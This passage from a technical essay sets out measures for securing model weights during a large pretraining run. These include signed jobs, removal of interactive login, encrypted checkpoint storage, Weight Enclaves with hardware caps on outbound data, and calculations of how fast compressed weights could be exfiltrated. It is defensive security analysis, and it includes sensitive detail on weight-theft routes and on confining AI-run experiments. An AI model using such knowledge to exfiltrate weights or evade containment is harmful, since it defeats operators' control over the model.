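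### Five steps to a smaller control plane

The scheduler is harder to reduce because some program must still start the processes, replace broken hosts and restart the run, but an operator can limit the scheduler's powers one at a time.

| Step | What it removes | What it costs | What the operator must trust in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated hosts | Other users' jobs, accounts and limits | Other projects can't borrow idle GPUs | Nothing new |
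| Fixed allocation | Queues and the software that chooses hosts | Spare hosts stand idle | The host list and each host's identity key |
| Signed job descriptions | The scheduler's power to start other programs | Every change needs review and signatures | Signing devices, image-building system, launcher on each host |
| No interactive login | Remote shells, debuggers and the use of stolen engineer accounts on the hosts | Engineers take longer to find faults | Approved diagnostic programs |
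| Storage that handles only ciphertext | Storage software and its administrators | Restarts stop if the key service fails | Key service, attestation, manufacturers' firmware keys |

**Dedicated hosts and fixed allocation.** The operator reserves the 2,048 hosts for the run and adds a fixed set of spares. A failure occurs every 3.1 hours, and Meta's figures suggest that 78 percent of failures are in hardware, so about six hosts a day might need repair. If each repair takes a week, the run needs 42 spares. These contain 336 GPUs and add 2 percent to the cost of the cluster.

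**Signed job descriptions.** Each host checks the job for itself, so it no longer has to believe the scheduler:

1. Two engineers review the job and sign a short file with keys that stay in hardware devices. The file contains the hash of the software image, one fixed command, the 2,090 permitted hosts, a version number and an expiry date.
2. The operator copies the file and the image to every host. The copying service needs no special trust because any change would break a signature or a hash.
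3. A small launcher on each host checks both signatures and makes sure that the host is on the list. It also rejects any version older than the last one it accepted.
4. The launcher starts the one approved command. After a failure, it accepts only three instructions from the central program: start, stop and take this position in the run.

The hosts store only public keys, so an intruder with root access on one host can't impersonate the engineers to the others, as they could if the hosts shared a MUNGE key. An attacker who took over the central program could stop the run but couldn't start the ten-line program that copies a checkpoint. One signature covers all 420 restarts, so nobody has to approve them at night.

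Changes to the training program would take longer. For SL4, RAND suggests at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to code that handles weights, so that several people have time to notice a malicious one. The run can usually continue on the old version meanwhile. If it had to stop, each 24-hour delay would take up 1.9 percent of the 54 days.

**No interactive login.** On many clusters, engineers diagnose a faulty host by opening a remote shell on it. Without a shell, they would need diagnostic programs that colleagues had signed in advance, and these programs should report test results rather than memory contents. If this added 30 hours of idle time, the run would lose 2.3 percent of its time. The loss could be larger, since Meta's engineers sometimes needed days to trace numerical errors even with ordinary access.

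**Storage that handles only ciphertext.** The client-side encryption described earlier achieves this for under three seconds of background work per save.

After all five steps, eight components have access to the weights instead of 15, with threads in the training process writing the checkpoints and the training GPUs doing the evaluation. Four have direct access: the GPUs, the training program, the operating system and the network. The other four are the launcher, the signing and image-building system, the key service with its attestation checks, and the controllers that restart hosts.

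The new components are smaller, but they may have flaws of their own. RAND advises organizations at SL1 to use established security products because home-made ones are more likely to add flaws than remove them. That advice applies less at higher levels. RAND expects popular machine learning platforms to fail the strict software review it proposes for SL4, because they depend on so many other packages. An operator would have to put great effort into securing them or build an alternative. A launcher that checks two signatures and starts one command is probably small enough for outside experts to read in full. The operator can also reduce the remaining software, for example by using a stripped-down operating system such as Bottlerocket, which RAND names as an option for running containers.

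### Weight Enclaves

The steps above limit what an attacker can start, but a zero-day in the training program or the kernel would still expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore put every system with direct access to protected weights inside a Weight Enclave. Its rules would apply to the worked run as follows:

- **Approved code only.** Hosts block all software except programs that the operator has tested and signed. Nobody may write or try out code interactively inside the enclave.
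- **One building.** Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.
- **A hardware cap on outgoing data.** Equipment at the boundary limits the rate, so software inside the enclave can't raise it.
- **Disks for anything larger.** Transfers beyond the cap travel on encrypted physical media.

The enclave sits inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. That network may span several sites, with two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between them. The enclave's racks also need shielding, because a state may be able to recover data from the radio signals that electronics give off.

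The cap determines where checkpoints can go. If the cap is 100 KB per second, the 1.34 TB of 16-bit weights would take about 155 days to leave the enclave, nearly three times the length of the run. Saving a checkpoint every 14 minutes produces about 10 GB per second on average, which is 100,000 times the cap, and a single checkpoint would take two and a half years to leave. The checkpoint store therefore has to be inside the enclave, and so do any evaluation hosts that regularly load new weights.

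The two dozen storage servers estimated earlier could sit next to the training hosts. Training text can stay outside because it only moves in. The weekly copy for a second site could leave on an encrypted disk.

A rate of 100 KB per second is ample for reporting progress, since a run with 20-second steps could send 2 MB of results after each step. Split among 2,048 hosts, that rate is only 49 bytes per second each, so a program inside the enclave has to summarize the hosts' logs first. The limit must also cover all exits together, because if each host had its own 100 KB per second connection to the outside, a thief could send out the weights in under two hours.

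### How low the cap has to be

The 155 days assume that the thief sends the weights at 16 bits each. To allow for rounding and other ways of shrinking the weights, RAND advises treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is. At SL3, it suggests that people running their own code next to the weights get outputs through an interface limited to, for example, 400 KB per hour. At SL4, it suggests limiting all connections out of the protected area to a combined total of about 5 percent of the weights' size per year.

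| Limit | 16-bit weights (1.34 TB) | 4-bit weights (336 GB) | A tenth of the 16-bit size (134 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB per second | 155 days | 39 days | 16 days |
| 5% of the weights per year (2.1 KB per second) | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 400 KB per hour (0.11 KB per second) | 380 years | 96 years | 38 years |

The 155-day figure greatly overstates the safety margin. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed 16 times or more with little loss of quality, so the operator must base the cap on the compressed size. RAND's 5 percent limit is a more sensible starting point than 100 KB per second, and it would still allow more than 40 KB of results per training step. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact threshold to be set according to the model's size and the attacker.

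Continued training gives some extra protection, because pieces of the weights stolen early in the run come from an older, weaker model and probably can't be combined with pieces stolen weeks later. This protection ends when the run does, so the cap has to stay in place for as long as the finished weights are worth stealing.

A cap doesn't protect small secrets, such as a 32-byte data key, which would pass through even the tightest limit in about a third of a second. A thief who has an encrypted checkpoint from outside the enclave and also controls a training process needs to smuggle out only that key. The disk at the second site therefore needs the same protections as the enclave, and no encrypted checkpoints should sit on ordinary company storage.

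### Shrink the software, encrypt, or cap the outflow

These measures reflect three strategies. One is to reduce the software until its owners can check all of it. In the Institute for Progress essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study, writes that leading AI companies can have codebases of up to billions of lines. Nevo wants US government agencies to help audit this code. Under the proposal, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools that rewrite insecure parts automatically. It would also make formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says, usable by companies without specialists.

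This is the only strategy of the three that makes theft, tampering and stoppage all harder, because it removes the flaws that attackers use for any of them, but it is also the slowest. The figure of billions of lines links to an article about Google's company-wide code collection, and a training host runs a tiny part of such a collection. That part still includes the kernel, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's CUDA. The operator can't rewrite any of these during a run, and can't read CUDA's code because it is closed-source. The strategy works best on the control plane, where a fixed run needs few functions.

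Encryption lets the operator keep large and possibly flawed software without trusting it with readable weights. It is available today for checkpoints and adds little overhead. It is not yet available for the memory of the training process, where the overhead is also high, as the slowdowns of 11 to 24 percent on a single protected host indicate.

Capping outbound data limits theft on the assumption that some attacker will eventually get in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no thief can have taken more than 10 GB over the network. The cap doesn't depend on the software having no flaws, so it is unusually strong against an attacker with fifty zero-days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also describes it as a strong guarantee and reports that Anthropic uses it.

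The guarantee covers only connections that pass through the cap. A forgotten maintenance link, a stolen disk or a dishonest employee with a storage device would get around the cap. It also wouldn't stop an attacker inside the enclave from corrupting the weights or halting the run, since neither requires sending anything out.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of use in mind. A public service has to send answers to millions of customers, and a thief can hide data in those answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that such services could tolerate tighter limits because text compresses much better than weights do. The most capable models would only answer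 a weaker model's questions, using a few bits, and the weaker model would write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* adds a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request.

Pretraining has no customers, so the objection about legitimate use is much weaker for the worked run. The cap and client-side encryption should come first. Both are possible with existing equipment, and together they cover the weights on the hosts and in storage. Signed jobs come next, since they stop an attacker who controls the scheduler from using it to steal the weights. Rewriting the remaining software is worth starting now but won't be finished in time for any run that starts this year.

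All of these measures together still fall short of RAND's benchmark of eight independent layers for SL5. Signed jobs don't count as an independent layer, because an attacker with a kernel zero-day could bypass the launcher on each host. The cap comes closest to being one, provided that separate hardware enforces it and nobody can change its settings from inside the enclave.

### The objection from flexible research

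Researchers who develop training software change code many times a day, open running programs to see what went wrong, and start small tests on whatever machines are free. Requiring tests and signatures for every program would slow this work. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Slower work could also weaken security, because a company that falls behind its rivals may drop the rules altogether.

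Thiergart and colleagues reply that most research doesn't need the protected weights. Their draft allows quick prototypes and code that humans haven't fully reviewed to run in the larger network, but only in confined environments. This includes experiments that an AI model writes and runs itself, which they expect to become a main use of such facilities. To save outgoing capacity, a protected model could send out only a plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave would carry it out.

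Pretraining a large model on a fixed program is the easiest case for this division, and fine-tuning and interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside, are the hardest. Both need the weights, and RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and interpretability gives its users full access to them. It proposes three replacements:

- Reviewed functions that run the model forwards or pass gradients back through it without ever returning the weights. Even a function that returns one weight at a time would be unsafe, because a thief could call it repeatedly.
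- A server on which researchers can run any code, with a strict limit on what comes out.
- An isolated room in which they can work freely but can't bring in or take out storage devices.

The limited server is the most attractive for researchers, but the operator needs to cap the whole server's output as well as each person's. RAND gives the example of 50 accounts with a monthly output of 1 GB each. An attacker who took over all 50 could collect the 336 GB of 4-bit weights in under seven months.

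These replacements have drawbacks of their own. A researcher who wants to look at an unexpected part of the model has to wait for a reviewed function or go to the isolated room. Splitting one training run across several buildings may become impossible, since the enclaves can't exchange gradients over a network. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about reinforcement learning in which staff carry gradients between sites on disks once a day, and list this as an open question.

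Another reply is that companies don't need to accept these drawbacks yet. Nevo proposes developing the tools in advance so that the country has the option of SL5 if AI systems become important enough to national security, and argues that this preparation doesn't itself slow AI development. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the group that produced the draft, the goal is for US companies to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. On the current path, according to the same page, AI is likely to start automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

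The argument for keeping the option open is sound for software, which a company can develop and test on a small cluster. It is weaker for buildings and chips, which take years, so the draft standard concentrates on those. An operator planning a cluster today can still prepare cheaply by putting the checkpoint store and evaluation hosts in the same building as the training hosts. The operator can then add the bandwidth limit later without moving any data. If the store and evaluation hosts are in a shared facility elsewhere, the operator would first have to build new storage and change every job that reads a checkpoint.
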